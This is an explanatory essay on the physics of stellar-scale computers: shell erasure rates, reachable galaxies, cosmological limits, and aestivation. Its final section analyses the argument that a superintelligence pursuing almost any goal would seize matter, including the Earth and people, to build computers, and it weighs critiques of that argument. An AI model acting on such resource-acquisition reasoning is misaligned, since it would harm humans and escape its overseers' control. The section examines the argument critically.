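In December 1999 Wei Dai told the Extropians list that the Matrioshka design was highly inefficient, because each computing element was "polluting everyone else with waste heat". Bradbury replied that his layers radiate only outwards, so each layer's heat powers the next. His reply accounts for the waste heat but doesn't show whether the extra layers add any computing. Wright addressed that question in his 2023 paper by calculating how much entropy a shell can add to the light passing through it.

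### The rate for a single shell

Erasing a bit adds at least k ln 2 of entropy to the surroundings, and a shell can shed entropy only by radiating it. Its maximum erasure rate is therefore the difference between the entropy it radiates each second and the entropy it receives in starlight each second, divided by k ln 2.

The shell's temperature comes from its energy balance. Call the star's surface temperature T* and its radius R*. The shell has to radiate as much power as the star:

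4πR²σT⁴ = 4πR*²σT*⁴

so T = T*√(R*/R). The Sun has a surface temperature of 5,772 K and a radius of 696,000 km, which puts a shell at the Earth's distance at 394 K.

Thermal light of energy E carries an entropy of 4E/3T, a third more than the same amount of heat passing between two objects at temperature T. Wright derives the extra third by imagining a radiator of area A that starts cold and warms up as more power flows into it. Each small addition of power dP carries away entropy at the rate dP/T. The first additions leave while the radiator is still cold, so they carry more entropy per joule. Since P = AσT⁴, each addition is 4AσT³dT, and adding up the entropy from zero to T gives

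∫4AσT² dT = (4/3)AσT³

or 4/3 times the power divided by the temperature. With L for the star's power, the limit on erasures per second is

r = (4/3)(L / k ln 2)(1/T − 1/T*) = (4/3)(L / kT ln 2)(1 − T/T*)

The last bracket is the Carnot efficiency, the largest share of heat that any engine working between T* and T can turn into work.

By this formula, a large cold shell uses only about three quarters of kT ln 2 of energy per erasure, which appears to violate the Landauer limit. Wright answers that the limit applies to each small amount of heat at its temperature when it leaves, and that some of the heat can leave in parts of the radiation that are effectively colder than the surface. The formula is best read as an upper limit on computation, because an ordinary radiator at one uniform temperature would miss this gain. Its extra third of entropy arises only as the light escapes into empty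 space.

Reaching the limit would also take optical circulators, devices that send light along different paths depending on its direction. Light entering the first port leaves by the second, but light entering the second leaves by a third. A shell fitted with circulators could absorb starlight without sending its own glow back to the star, and pass the energy through a long series of engines at lower and lower temperatures. Wright uses circulators, much as Dyson used his "crude and clumsy" methods, to show that physics allows the limit.

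For the Sun and a shell at the Earth's distance, L / (kT ln 2) is 1.02 × 10^47 per second and the Carnot efficiency is 93 per cent, so the shell can erase about 1.3 × 10^47 bits per second. Wright (2020) left out the factor of 4/3 and gave roughly 10^47. He corrected the omission in the later paper.

### Adding a shell inside it

Now put a second shell at a tenth of the Earth's distance, where it settles at 1,245 K. The inner shell receives sunlight at 5,772 K, and the outer one receives the inner shell's glow at 1,245 K. The same power passes through both. If T1 is the inner temperature, T2 the outer one and C stands for 4L / 3k ln 2, the rates are

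inner: C(1/T1 − 1/T*)

outer: C(1/T2 − 1/T1)

Adding the two rates cancels 1/T1 and leaves C(1/T2 − 1/T*), the rate the outer shell would have on its own. The inner shell does some of the erasures, and the outer shell does that many fewer, because the light reaching it already carries the entropy from the inner shell's erasures. The total depends only on the temperatures at which light leaves the star and the machine, so adding more shells in between wouldn't change it.

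Real engines fall short of the Carnot efficiency. For example, Wright models engines that first turn starlight into heat and then move that heat at a finite speed. Their efficiency is 1 − (T/T*)^m with m = 1/2, whereas an ideal engine would have m = 1. The table compares the erasure rates for ideal engines and these engines, in units of 10^47 erasures per second.

| | Inner shell, 1,245 K | Outer shell, 394 K | Total |
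|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal engines, outer shell only | – | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Ideal engines, both shells | 0.34 | 0.93 | 1.26 |
| Weaker engines, outer shell only | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weaker engines, both shells | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.82 |

Apart from rounding, the ideal pair computes as much as the single shell, while the weaker pair computes 18 per cent less. The weaker pair's outer shell can turn only 44 per cent of the inner shell's radiation into work, compared with 74 per cent of direct sunlight. The inner shell cannot make up the difference because each of its erasures takes more than three times as much energy. Wright shows that an inner shell lowers the total for every m between 0 and 1, whatever the two temperatures. Since each shell also needs its own navigation, collectors and radiators, he concludes that computers at the Landauer limit belong in one outer shell.

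His comparison starts with the outer shell, though, and builders might well start with the inner one. Adding the outer shell to an existing inner shell would almost quadruple the ideal total, from 0.34 to 1.26. A civilisation that built outwards would gain from every new layer, even if it could later scrap the old ones at no loss.

There is also a case for nested shells. The inner shell does more than a quarter of the ideal pair's computing with a hundredth of the outer shell's area, and light crosses it in 100 seconds, compared with nearly 17 minutes for the outer shell. Bradbury placed each layer as close to the star as its materials could withstand, partly to shorten these delays. Wright's formula counts erasures but leaves out message delays. For a problem that needs quick communication, a builder might accept the 18 per cent loss.

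### When reused heat does help

The result changes if each operation takes the same energy at every temperature. The rate of computation then depends only on how much work the engines supply, and a cold shell no longer gets more operations from each joule.

Wright's example has five shells, at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K, around a star at 6,000 K. With ideal engines, the innermost shell turns 83 per cent of the star's power into work, and each of the others turns 67 to 70 per cent. Together they supply about 3.6 times the star's output as work (Wright gives 3.56), while a single shell at 10 K would supply just under the star's output. The total can exceed the star's output because a joule that does work in the first shell turns into heat at 1,000 K, and the next shell can get work out of it again. Even an infinite number of shells between 1,000 K and 10 K would reach only 5.4 times the star's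 output.

The gain is smaller for shells that would be easier to supply with material. With ideal engines, a pair with one shell at a tenth of the Earth's distance from the Sun and the other at the full distance would do 58 per cent more work than the outer shell alone, or 32 per cent more with the weaker engines.

Today's chips nearly meet the condition, because the ½CV² that an ordinary transistor loses at each switch doesn't depend on temperature. Nested shells of such chips would compute more than one shell if the inner ones could withstand the heat. But the best AI hardware of 2026 uses roughly ten thousand to a million times the Landauer minimum for the bits each operation erases, so its owners could gain far more from better chips than from four extra shells.

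Better chips would also weaken the case for nesting. A conventional switch needs perhaps 100kT to work reliably, which is well above the limit but still proportional to temperature. Computers whose energy use scales with temperature do best in a single cold shell, just as computers at the limit do. The exception therefore applies only to computers whose energy use stays fixed as they get colder, not to all inefficient ones.

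It is hard to say whether Bradbury's own computers qualify. He thought single-electron silicon devices or superconductors might do better than Drexler's rod logic at some temperatures. Layers of ordinary electronics would qualify, but cold layers that used less energy per operation would qualify less, or not at all. Rod logic is reversible, so friction matters as well as erasure, and Bradbury gives no figure in his message for how the rods' losses change with temperature. A reversible computer must still erase its errors, and Wright expects this error erasure to favour much the same arrangement as ordinary erasure does.

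Bradbury's efficiency figures, 30 per cent for one layer and 80 to 90 per cent for the whole stack, raise a separate difficulty. Computers release the energy they use as heat, so the star's full power reaches every layer. Five layers that each turned 30 per cent of it into work would together do work equal to 150 per cent of the star's output. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent would instead fit five or six layers that each used up 30 per cent of the energy left over by the previous one.

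If the layers could maintain 30 per cent efficiency at every temperature, nesting would help even at the Landauer limit. The 1,245 K shell would add about a third to the computing of the 394 K shell without reducing what the cooler shell could do. But in both of Wright's models, as in reality, a heat engine gets less work from heat that is closer to its own temperature. Bradbury would need converters that perform about as well on a dull red glow as on sunlight.

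### What more material buys

A builder can use the material for inner shells to enlarge the outer one instead. A larger shell is colder, so each erasure takes less energy. Far from the star, the computing rate r grows with the square root of the shell's radius. If the thickness stays the same, the mass grows with the square of the radius, so the rate is proportional to the fourth root of the mass. Doubling the material therefore raises the rate by only about 19 per cent, and a builder would need sixteen times the material to double it.

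| Shell temperature | Distance (Earth's = 1) | Relative material | Bits erased per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.15 | 0.024 | 0.44 × 10^47 |
| 394 K | 1 | 1 | 1.3 × 10^47 |
| 77 K | 26 | 680 | 6.8 × 10^47 |

The 1,000 K shell does about a third as much computing as the 394 K shell with a fortieth of the material. Lowering the temperature from 394 K to the 77 K that Bradbury wanted for superconductors takes 680 times the material and yields 5.4 times the computing.

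If there is too little material for a complete shell, it is best placed close to the star. A satellite there catches far more light, which more than makes up for the extra energy each erasure needs. For a single satellite at the Landauer limit, Wright's formula gives the highest erasure rate at 16/9 of the star's radius from its centre. For the Sun, that is about 540,000 km above the surface, where the satellite would be at 4,300 K, about as hot as the most heat-resistant solids known can stand. In practice, the distance depends on how much heat the machinery can tolerate. At 1,000 K, each square metre of satellite erases about fifteen times as many bits as it would at the Earth's distance.

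As the number of satellites grows, they begin to block each other's light, and at some point the swarm would compute more if it were moved outwards. For satellites on random orbits, Wright finds that the best distance for computing is about 70 per cent of the radius of a complete shell with the same total area. Material that could form a full shell at the Earth's distance would compute the most at 0.7 of that distance, where about an eighth of the sunlight would escape through the gaps. By his formula, the swarm would compute about 72 per cent as much as the full shell.

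### Sandberg's shell at 6 K

Sandberg had looked for the best size in 1999 and found a far larger shell. In his model, sunlight warms the shell, and an engine then works between the shell and the cold of space, which he takes as 3 K. A bigger shell is colder, so each erasure costs less, but the engine has a smaller temperature difference to exploit. The number of erasures is proportional to

(1/T)(1 − 3/T)

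which is greatest when T is 6 K, twice the temperature of space. Sandberg puts this shell 6.8 × 10^14 m from the Sun, about 4,500 times the Earth's distance or 630 light-hours. A message would take 52 days to cross it.

He prints a capacity of 1.2 × 10^50 erasures per second, but his own equations give a much lower number:

(4 × 10^26 W × ½) / (k × 6 K × ln 2) ≈ 3.5 × 10^48

The printed figure is about 34 times too high. It can't be right under any interpretation, because using the Sun's entire output at 3 K would erase only about 1.4 × 10^49 bits per second. Wright puts the maximum for the Sun at 10^49 bits per second, assuming the surroundings are at about 4 K because starlight warms them slightly.

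In Wright's formula, the computation rate doesn't peak at 6 K but keeps rising as the shell gets colder, until the background radiation matters. This is because his engines work directly between the starlight and the shell, so a colder shell makes them more efficient. At 6 K the formula gives about 9 × 10^48, roughly 70 times the rate for a shell at the Earth's distance.

The two writers agree about the practical problems. Sandberg called his optimum "obviously far too large to be practical" because of the material it would need and the communication delays. Bradbury's 10^26 kg spread over it would come to 17 milligrams per square metre. Wright mentions opaque metal films, close to the theoretical minimum thickness, that weigh about six times as much per square metre and only absorb light. Sunlight would also push away a shell this light unless the builders found a way to shed the momentum.

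Sandberg sketched a shell that someone might build at the Earth's distance from the Sun, running at 395 K, and assumed it would turn 30 per cent of the sunlight into work. He calculated that it could perform 7.9 × 10^45 bit erasures per second, but this calculation also contains an error, because it uses 3 × 10^25 W when 30 per cent of the Sun's output is 1.2 × 10^26 W. The correct power would allow about 3.2 × 10^46 erasures per second, a quarter of Wright's ceiling at that distance. Sandberg's shell would also perform 10^51 operations per second, so nearly all of its computing would have to be reversible, with no more than about one operation in 30,000 erasing a bit.

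He suggested that a practical shell might beam its power to processors elsewhere. Dai made a similar proposal to Bradbury, with separate units for collecting energy, computing and erasing. By Wright's formulas, a shell at the Earth's distance could export 97 per cent of the Sun's power as a laser beam and would cool to about 160 K. But the distant computer would have to radiate all that power, and to stay at 394 K it would need almost as much radiator area as the shell. The arrangement would compute about 4 per cent more than a single shell while using nearly twice the surface. Adding the same material to the single shell would increase its computation by about 20 per cent.

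## How much computing the reachable universe allows

A shell around the Sun at the Earth's distance could erase about 10^47 bits per second. A civilisation that wanted more would have to travel to other stars, and the expansion of space limits how many it could ever reach.

### Why there is a horizon

Distant galaxies move apart because the space between them stretches. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) describes the stretching with a scale factor, *a*, which is 1 today and will be 2 once the distances between far-apart galaxies have doubled. Gravity holds each galaxy and galaxy cluster together, so they don't grow. In the standard model of cosmology, the expansion accelerates because of dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space. In the long run, *a* will double every 12 billion years.

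Cosmologists often use comoving distance, which works like a map drawn at today's scale. A galaxy stays at nearly the same point on the map while the real distances grow. Light covers less of the map each year as a increases, and the most it can ever cover is

D = ∫ c dt / a(t)

taken from now into the infinite future. If a had already settled into its long-run growth, D would be 12/ln 2, or 17.3 billion light-years. Space is currently expanding somewhat faster than that, and Ord puts the limit at 16.5 billion light-years. Light that leaves today will never get to anything further away.

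The sphere inside this limit is the reachable universe, which Ord calls the "affectable universe". It holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those in the observable universe, and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. It includes some galaxies that recede faster than light, because expansion also carries a light signal along, so the signal can sometimes catch up with them.

About three galaxies move out of reach every year. A delay of a million years would lose 0.02 per cent of those now reachable, and a delay of a billion years would lose about 20 per cent. Ord concludes that waiting a year would be worthwhile if it made the ships faster, or the civilisation more likely to survive until launch, by even one part in five billion. After about 150 billion years, only the Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies bound to our own by gravity, would remain in reach.

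A ship that keeps up a constant fraction f of light speed gets f times as far as light and can reach f³ times as many galaxies, so at 10 per cent of light speed a civilisation would reach a thousandth of the galaxies that light could. A ship that coasts reaches fewer, because the expansion of the universe gradually slows it relative to the galaxies it passes.

### Sending the probes

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out what it would take to send a self-copying machine to every galaxy within range. They would launch the probes from fixed installations such as coilguns, which accelerate objects magnetically, so that a probe needs fuel only for stopping. A rocket that has to shed speed v and land a mass m must start with

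M = m × exp(artanh(v/c) / s)

where s is the exhaust speed as a fraction of light speed. They took s as 0.04 for nuclear fission, 0.084 for fusion and 0.57 for antimatter. The payload is a 30-gram replicator, which would land on an asteroid or planet and build everything else from local material.

| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speed (share of light speed) | 50% | 80% | 99% |
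| Launch mass | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg |
| Reach (billion light-years) | 4.0 | 7.6 | 13.3 |
| Galaxies in reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion |
| Probes per galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Time to collect the energy | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |

The last row assumes that a Dyson swarm captures all of the Sun's light and turns a third of it into power, and that the launchers waste half of that power. Armstrong and Sandberg would build the swarm by taking Mercury apart, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels and using the power from each batch of collectors to make the next. If it took five years to turn mined material into a working collector, dismantling the planet would take 31 years.

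The fastest probes need the most spares because dust does more damage at higher speeds. At 99 per cent of light speed, a collision with a grain of about a billionth of a gram releases as much energy as an exploding grenade.

The least certain number is the replicator's mass of 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg chose it by analogy with nature, where a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak, but an acorn lands in soil and doesn't have to build up an industry. Their upper limit is a 500-tonne replicator from a 1980 design. Launching that everywhere would take about 900 to 11,000 years of the swarm's output, which is still brief by cosmic standards. The antimatter figure assumes that making the fuel wastes little energy, whereas present accelerators waste nearly all of it.

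Durability may be a harder problem than energy. By Ord's figures, even a probe travelling at light speed would need 30 billion years to get to half of the reachable galaxies, more than twice the present age of the universe, and it would still have to work when it arrived. Ord's alternative is to travel in shorter hops and rebuild at each stop.

### Bostrom's totals

The best-known estimate of how much such an expansion could compute comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He multiplies and divides a few round numbers to get 10^85 operations, enough to simulate 10^58 human lives.

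| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stars reached | 10^20 | probes at 99% of light speed |
| Operations per second per star | 10^47 | 10^26 W, used near the Landauer limit |
| Running time | 10^18 s | rough lifetime of a star |
| **Total operations** | **10^85** | product of the three |
| Operations per second per mind | 10^18 | estimate for an emulated brain |
| Length of a life | 3 × 10^9 s | 100 years |
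| **Lives** | **10^58** | total divided by about 10^27 operations per life |

The power of a star is the most certain of these inputs. The number of stars depends on the speed of the probes, and Bostrom's count falls to 6 × 10^18 at half the speed of light. It also depends on the average number of stars per galaxy. Bostrom's count implies about 50 billion, and Ord's range for the reachable universe implies between that and a hundred times as many.

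The figure of 10^47 operations is a guess about technology, since it treats each operation as one erased bit and assumes hardware that nobody has built. If computers never got past the limit that Ho and colleagues estimated for conventional chips, 25 to 2,500 times the Landauer energy, the total would fall from 10^85 to between about 4 × 10^81 and 4 × 10^83. Bostrom presents 10^85 as a minimum because reversible computing, colder machines or other sources of energy could raise it, but it is a minimum only for a civilisation that can already compute near the Landauer limit.

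The running time of 10^18 seconds is also questionable. It equals 32 billion years, about as long as the fastest ships would take to reach half of the galaxies. Most of today's Sun-like stars would have burnt out by then, leaving dim red dwarfs and stars that formed later. The builders could make up the loss from other sources, such as black holes. Ord notes that matter spiralling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as energy, while stars radiate less than 0.1 per cent of theirs as light.

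The number of simulated lives also depends on how much computing it takes to run a human mind, and estimates of that differ by many orders of magnitude. The count assumes that every computer runs only human minds. For comparison, Bostrom estimates about 10^35 lives for biological humans, assuming that one star in ten has a habitable planet that supports a billion people for a billion years.

### Two limits near 10^120

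Two physics papers give much larger totals, and the totals happen to be almost the same. In 2002 Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, calculated how many operations all the matter in the universe could have performed since the Big Bang. He took the energy in a sphere whose radius is the distance light travels in the age of the universe, t. With matter of density ρ, this is roughly ρc²(ct)³. Dividing by ħ gives the greatest number of operations per second, by the Margolus–Levitin bound, and multiplying by t gives the total:

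ρc⁵t⁴/ħ ≈ 10^120

Lloyd estimated that matter and radiation could store 10^90 bits. Storing information in gravity as well might raise that to 10^120, though nobody has the quantum theory of gravity needed to check. He ignored factors such as 2π in all his estimates.

Lloyd offered three readings of these numbers. They are the most that any computer made from all this matter could have done so far, the least that a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe's history directly, and, if the universe is regarded as a computer, the size of the computation it has performed. He admitted that the third reading was controversial.

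Some easily stated problems require more computation than these totals allow. *The Whole Universe Can't Search 500 Bits* (Omohundro, 2014) uses a later version of Lloyd's estimate, 10^122 operations, which is far less than the roughly 3 × 10^150 possible combinations of 500 bits. This rules out trying every combination one at a time, but Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, would need only about 10^75 steps.

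Krauss and Starkman (2004), in *Universal Limits on Computation*, asked how much information one observer could process in the entire future. Their observer sends out machines at nearly the speed of light, which turn all the matter they find into radiation and beam it home. Anything beyond half the horizon distance is useless, because its energy could never get back. This leaves an eighth of the volume. Expansion also stretches the returning light and weakens it, and in the end 3.5 × 10^67 J arrives, 1/64 of the energy of the matter within the horizon. (Their calculation thins the matter out as space expands, although a comoving region always contains the same amount. Without that step, the energy would be about three times higher.)

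"Universal Limits on Computation" (Krauss and Starkman, 2004) divides the total energy a civilization could ever collect by the minimum heat released by erasing one bit at the coldest temperature the universe will reach, roughly 3 × 10^-30 K. This gives a limit of 1.35 × 10^120 bits processed. A technology that doubled its computing power every 18 months would reach that limit in about 600 years.

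The two papers count different things. Lloyd's is a speed limit: a bit needs energy in order to flip but doesn't use it up, so the same joule can serve again and again. Krauss and Starkman have a fixed budget, in which each erasure permanently spends some energy. At Lloyd's maximum speed, their 3.5 × 10^67 J could perform 1.35 × 10^120 reversible steps in about 200 billion years and then carry on, paying only for the errors it had to erase. The totals agree because both come down to the square of the age of the universe measured in Planck times, apart from a few numerical factors. (The Planck time, 5.4 × 10^-44 s, is the scale at which gravity and quantum effects become equally important.)

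Bostrom's total is smaller than Krauss and Starkman's by a factor of 10^35, and nearly all of the gap comes from temperature. Each erasure at 300 K takes 10^32 times as much energy as one at Krauss and Starkman's final temperature. The rest of the gap comes from the energy available. Bostrom's stars emit about 10^64 J over their lifetimes, and Krauss and Starkman assume some 3,500 times as much.

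Their energy figure is also very generous, because it counts dark matter, which nobody knows how to use. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) lists the matter a civilisation could reach at 99 per cent of light speed. By mass, 85 per cent of it is dark matter, 14 per cent is thin gas between the galaxies, 0.8 per cent is stars, and about 0.001 per cent is planets and other solid bodies.

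### Endless thought on finite energy

In *Time Without End* (1979), Dyson had argued that there need be no final total at all. He assumed that a living thing could slow down as it cooled, so that at half the temperature it would think half as fast on a quarter of the power. Each thought would then take half as much energy. Suppose a society has a million thoughts, cools to half its temperature, has another million, and so on. If the first million takes energy E, the whole series takes

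E + E/2 + E/4 + E/8 + … = 2E

Dyson's hypothetical creatures would think an infinite number of thoughts using a finite amount of energy. A very cold body radiates heat more slowly than its thinking produces it, so the creatures would hibernate for longer and longer periods while their radiators kept working.

The scheme needs surroundings that cool forever. Dyson wrote before astronomers discovered, in the late 1990s, that the expansion is accelerating. If the cause is a cosmological constant, which is dark energy whose density never changes, there will always be a horizon. A horizon of this kind should give off faint radiation, much as a black hole does, with a temperature of

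T = ħH / 2πk

where H is the rate of expansion. Sandberg and colleagues put this at 2.7 × 10^-30 K. The background radiation, now at 2.7 K, will cool to that level in a little over a trillion years and get no colder. Dyson's series can therefore halve the temperature only about a hundred times. After that, every million thoughts takes as much energy as the last, and any finite supply runs out. Refrigerating the machine further wouldn't save any energy overall.

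Ord adds that some plans for endless survival require a structure that keeps growing, but anything that drifts more than 17.3 billion light-years away can never return or send a signal back.

### Waiting for the cold

A floor of 2.7 × 10^-30 K is 10^30 times colder than space is today. Sandberg and colleagues therefore argued that a civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible should gather resources now and save them until space has cooled. At the final temperature, the mass-energy of the Earth could be used to erase more bits than the mass-energy of the whole observable universe could today. They called the wait "aestivation", the word for sleeping through a hot summer, and suggested that it might explain why astronomers see no aliens.

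Computing produces heat, so a machine must run extremely slowly to stay at the lowest temperatures. The table gives their three cases for a civilisation 50 million parsecs (163 million light-years) in radius that uses up the ordinary matter of a supercluster, a large group of galaxy clusters. The last column compares each total with what the same energy would allow at 3 K.

| Working temperature | Running time | Bits erased | Gain |
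|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 × 10^-6 K | 10^33 years | 2.5 × 10^90 | 400,000 |
| 10^-8 K | about 6 × 10^44 years | 10^93 | 10^8 |
| about 10^-30 K | about 10^130 years | 10^115 | 10^30 |

The paper gives 10^80 erasures for the first case, but its own values for power and temperature yield the figure shown here. In the coldest case, the machine needs 10^17 years to cool down after erasing a single bit. The paper treats the middle case as more realistic, since quantum effects would cause errors in colder machines. Some theories predict that protons decay, though nobody has observed this. If protons last only 10^33 or 10^34 years, only the first case would have time to finish, and the gain would be less than a millionfold.

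Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, objected to a step that comes before any of these numbers. The Bennett here is the physicist who showed how to compute reversibly. Erasing a bit means moving its entropy somewhere else, and Sandberg and colleagues had assumed that it must go into the background radiation. It could instead go into any object that has less entropy than it could have. If an object has entropy S and could hold S_max with the same energy, it has room for

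(S_max − S) / (k ln 2)

erased bits, whatever the temperature of space. Take a hot rock and a cold one. An engine running between them can power the erasures and put the entropy into the cold rock, until both are at the same temperature. The number of erasures would be the same in a trillion years, so waiting gains nothing.

Bennett and colleagues agree that patience would eventually pay, once a civilisation controlled all the matter in reach and had brought it to a uniform temperature. By their formula, a store of heat at temperature T_R can then erase

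(C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

bits by letting its heat flow into space at temperature T, where C is the store's heat capacity. Suppose both start at the same temperature and space becomes a thousand times colder. A civilisation that waits gets 992 units of C / k ln 2. One that uses up the difference each time space cools by 1 per cent gets 0.03 units in total.

The universe is nowhere near that state. Stars are pouring light into empty space, and each uses up room for entropy, the scarce resource that a careful civilisation would want to keep. Sandberg and colleagues counted energy instead when they reasoned that aestivators could let the stars burn, since fusion turns only about 0.07 per cent of a star's mass into light. On Bennett and colleagues' account, a civilisation planning for the far future has good reason to act now and take control of as much matter as it can.

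I think the objection defeats the case for sleeping through the present era, but it doesn't reduce the maximum amount of computing possible later. Krauss and Starkman calculated their total for the lowest possible temperature. Sandberg had confirmed to the critics that their summary of the argument was fair. Ord, writing two years later, still describes waiting as the way to get the most computing from each galaxy, though he notes the criticism and doubts that hardware could work reliably at such low temperatures. Bennett and colleagues also warn that both sides use a simplified model of the background radiation. In reality the radiation thins out as it cools, and a finite region contains only a limited amount of it to absorb heat.

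### If dark energy is changing

All of these limits depend on what dark energy does in the far future. Cosmologists describe it by w, its pressure divided by its energy density. A cosmological constant has w = −1. Ord works through the alternatives:

| Long-run value of w | Expansion | Effect on a civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | becomes infinite in a finite time | a "Big Rip" tears everything apart, even atoms |
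| −1 | exponential | the limits described above |
| Between −1 and −1/3 | accelerating, but slower than exponential | the number of reachable galaxies is still finite |
| Between −1/3 and 0 | slowing down | no limit on the number of reachable galaxies |

When Ord wrote, measurements put w within about 10 per cent of −1. In March 2025 the team behind the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps millions of galaxies from Arizona, reported signs that dark energy is weakening. The data favoured changing dark energy over a constant by 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which supernova measurements the team included. Physicists usually want five before they claim a discovery.

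If the result holds, the figures for reach and final temperature will need recalculating, but the measurements don't determine the new values. The DESI team summarised the past behaviour of w with the formula w = w₀ + w_a(1 − a), and one fit gives about −0.75 for w₀ and −0.9 for w_a. Extended into the future, w would pass −1/3 when the universe is about one and a half times its present size. But w would then keep rising forever, which is physically implausible, so the formula doesn't work as a forecast.

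If w instead settled between −1 and −1/3, the horizon would remain, but H and the horizon's temperature would keep falling, so Krauss and Starkman's fixed total would no longer apply. If w stayed below −1, the horizon would get hotter, and waiting to compute would be a mistake. Krauss and Starkman calculate that at w = −1.2, a network of computers that each use their local matter early could do up to 10^10 times as much computing as one central machine that collects the energy first.

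The largest change would come if w rose above −1/3 and stayed there. Light could then pass any number of galaxies, and the temperature of space would fall towards zero. Ord thinks Dyson's scheme might just work in such a universe, although he doubts that a civilisation would gain unlimited matter. Most of the matter may decay before the civilisation reaches it, and other civilisations would probably claim some of the rest. But in an earlier paper, *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), Krauss and Starkman concluded that eternal material life is implausible in any universe, whether or not its expansion accelerates.

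## Why a superintelligence might turn matter into computers

Physics permits a computer around a star, and according to the standard argument, almost any ambitious goal would give a superintelligence a reason to build one. The usual example is a machine whose only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unproven conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested that such a machine might consume the Earth to build more supercomputers. In Bostrom's version, from *Superintelligence*, the machine turns the whole solar system, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer, into computronium.

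The machine needs no malice to do this. The argument has four premises:

1. The machine has a goal that more computing would serve.
2. More computing keeps helping, however much the machine already has.
3. The machine can turn matter into computers cheaply.
4. Nothing that it values or fears outweighs the gain.

The third premise depends mostly on self-copying machinery, which would let Armstrong and Sandberg's builders dismantle Mercury in 31 years. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes a similar argument about reaching other stars. Once a self-copying probe exists, a civilisation can settle much of the observable universe with only the resources needed to launch one. Bostrom accepts that an agent without such technology may often find that expansion isn't worth the resources it takes.

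The other three premises concern motives. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. In an earlier paper, Omohundro (2007) had argued that the drive for efficiency would lead to atomically precise structures, reversible computing and virtual replacements for physical things. This comes close to describing computronium running simulated worlds.

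Bostrom generalised the idea as instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, under which almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* compares the resulting predictions to those of a chess spectator, who can't predict a much stronger player's moves but can predict that the player will win.

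### What the matter would become

Taking matter and turning it into computers are different predictions, and only some goals lead to both.

| Final goal | Role of computing | What most of the matter becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Settle the Riemann hypothesis | finds and checks the answer | computers |
| Calculate digits of pi | is the goal itself | computers |
| Run as many simulated lives as possible | is the goal itself | computers |
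| Make paperclips | plans the manufacturing | paperclips |

The paperclip maximiser is Bostrom's stock example of an agent with an arbitrary goal. Suppose it controls a mass M and puts a share x of it into computers. If its planning lets it turn a fraction e of the rest into paperclips, it ends up with a mass M(1 − x)e of paperclips. Since e can't exceed 1, adding computers soon uses up more matter than better planning saves. Raising e from 98 to 99 per cent is worth giving up only about 1 per cent of the matter, and the maximiser would probably recycle its computers into paperclips at the end. Instrumental convergence therefore gives such an agent a reason to take the solar system apart, but it would build a Matrioshka brain only temporarily, if at all.

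### Whether the returns run out

A machine built to prove the Riemann hypothesis would gain little from size if it tried every possible proof. A shell of computers at the Earth's distance from the Sun could erase about 2 × 10^64 bits in five billion years. Even if checking a candidate proof took only one erasure, the longest strings the shell could check exhaustively would be 213 bits, or about 26 characters of text. Doubling the machine would add one bit to that length. A superintelligence would search more cleverly, but nobody knows how much it would gain from extra hardware.

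Bostrom replies that returns can diminish steeply without running out. If p(r) is the chance of success with resources r, an agent that cares only about success should acquire more whenever

p(r + Δr) − p(r) > cost

with the cost measured in lost chances of success. When expansion is nearly free, a tiny gain is enough. His most extreme case is an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still use more resources to check that there were 32, then check again, and go on checking for as long as it had nothing better to do.

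He applies the same reasoning to an agent that cares only about its home planet. It could use the rest of the cosmos to build computers that work out the best use of the planet and defences that protect it. Impatience wouldn't necessarily stop the expansion either. An agent that heavily discounts the future gives little weight to resources it will collect in 100 million years, but equally little to the resources it will use to launch the probe then.

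These cases hold only if the agent has no better alternative and conversion has no relevant downside for it. As the returns shrink, weaker competing preferences are enough to stop it. Suppose another round of conversion raises the chance of a correct answer by 10^-15. A machine that valued an intact Earth a billionth as much as a correct answer would leave the Earth alone. The second premise therefore depends on a very strong version of the fourth.

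Gathering resources can also delay an agent's goal. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives the example of an agent that wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources would only keep the customer waiting. Similarly, a Riemann machine that expected to finish within ten years would have no use for computers that took thirty years to build.

Designers could also give the machine a goal with a threshold, such as being 95 per cent sure of the answer. Bostrom warns in *Superintelligence* that the machine might still convert the solar system into computers, because that plan would pass the threshold too. The threshold removes the machine's reason to prefer the extreme plan but doesn't rule it out.

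### Useful to have, rational to pursue

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the part of the argument that is hardest to dispute, that the best result an agent can expect can't get worse if the agent gains new options, keeps all its old ones and loses nothing else in the process. But acquiring resources takes time, changes the environment and may provoke a response, so this doesn't show that acquiring them is worthwhile.

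Gallow thinks Bostrom's argument overlooks this gap. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some of his colleagues have replied that such drawbacks would be small for a superintelligence. He answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so they are assuming they know what it wants, which the orthogonality thesis was supposed to rule out.

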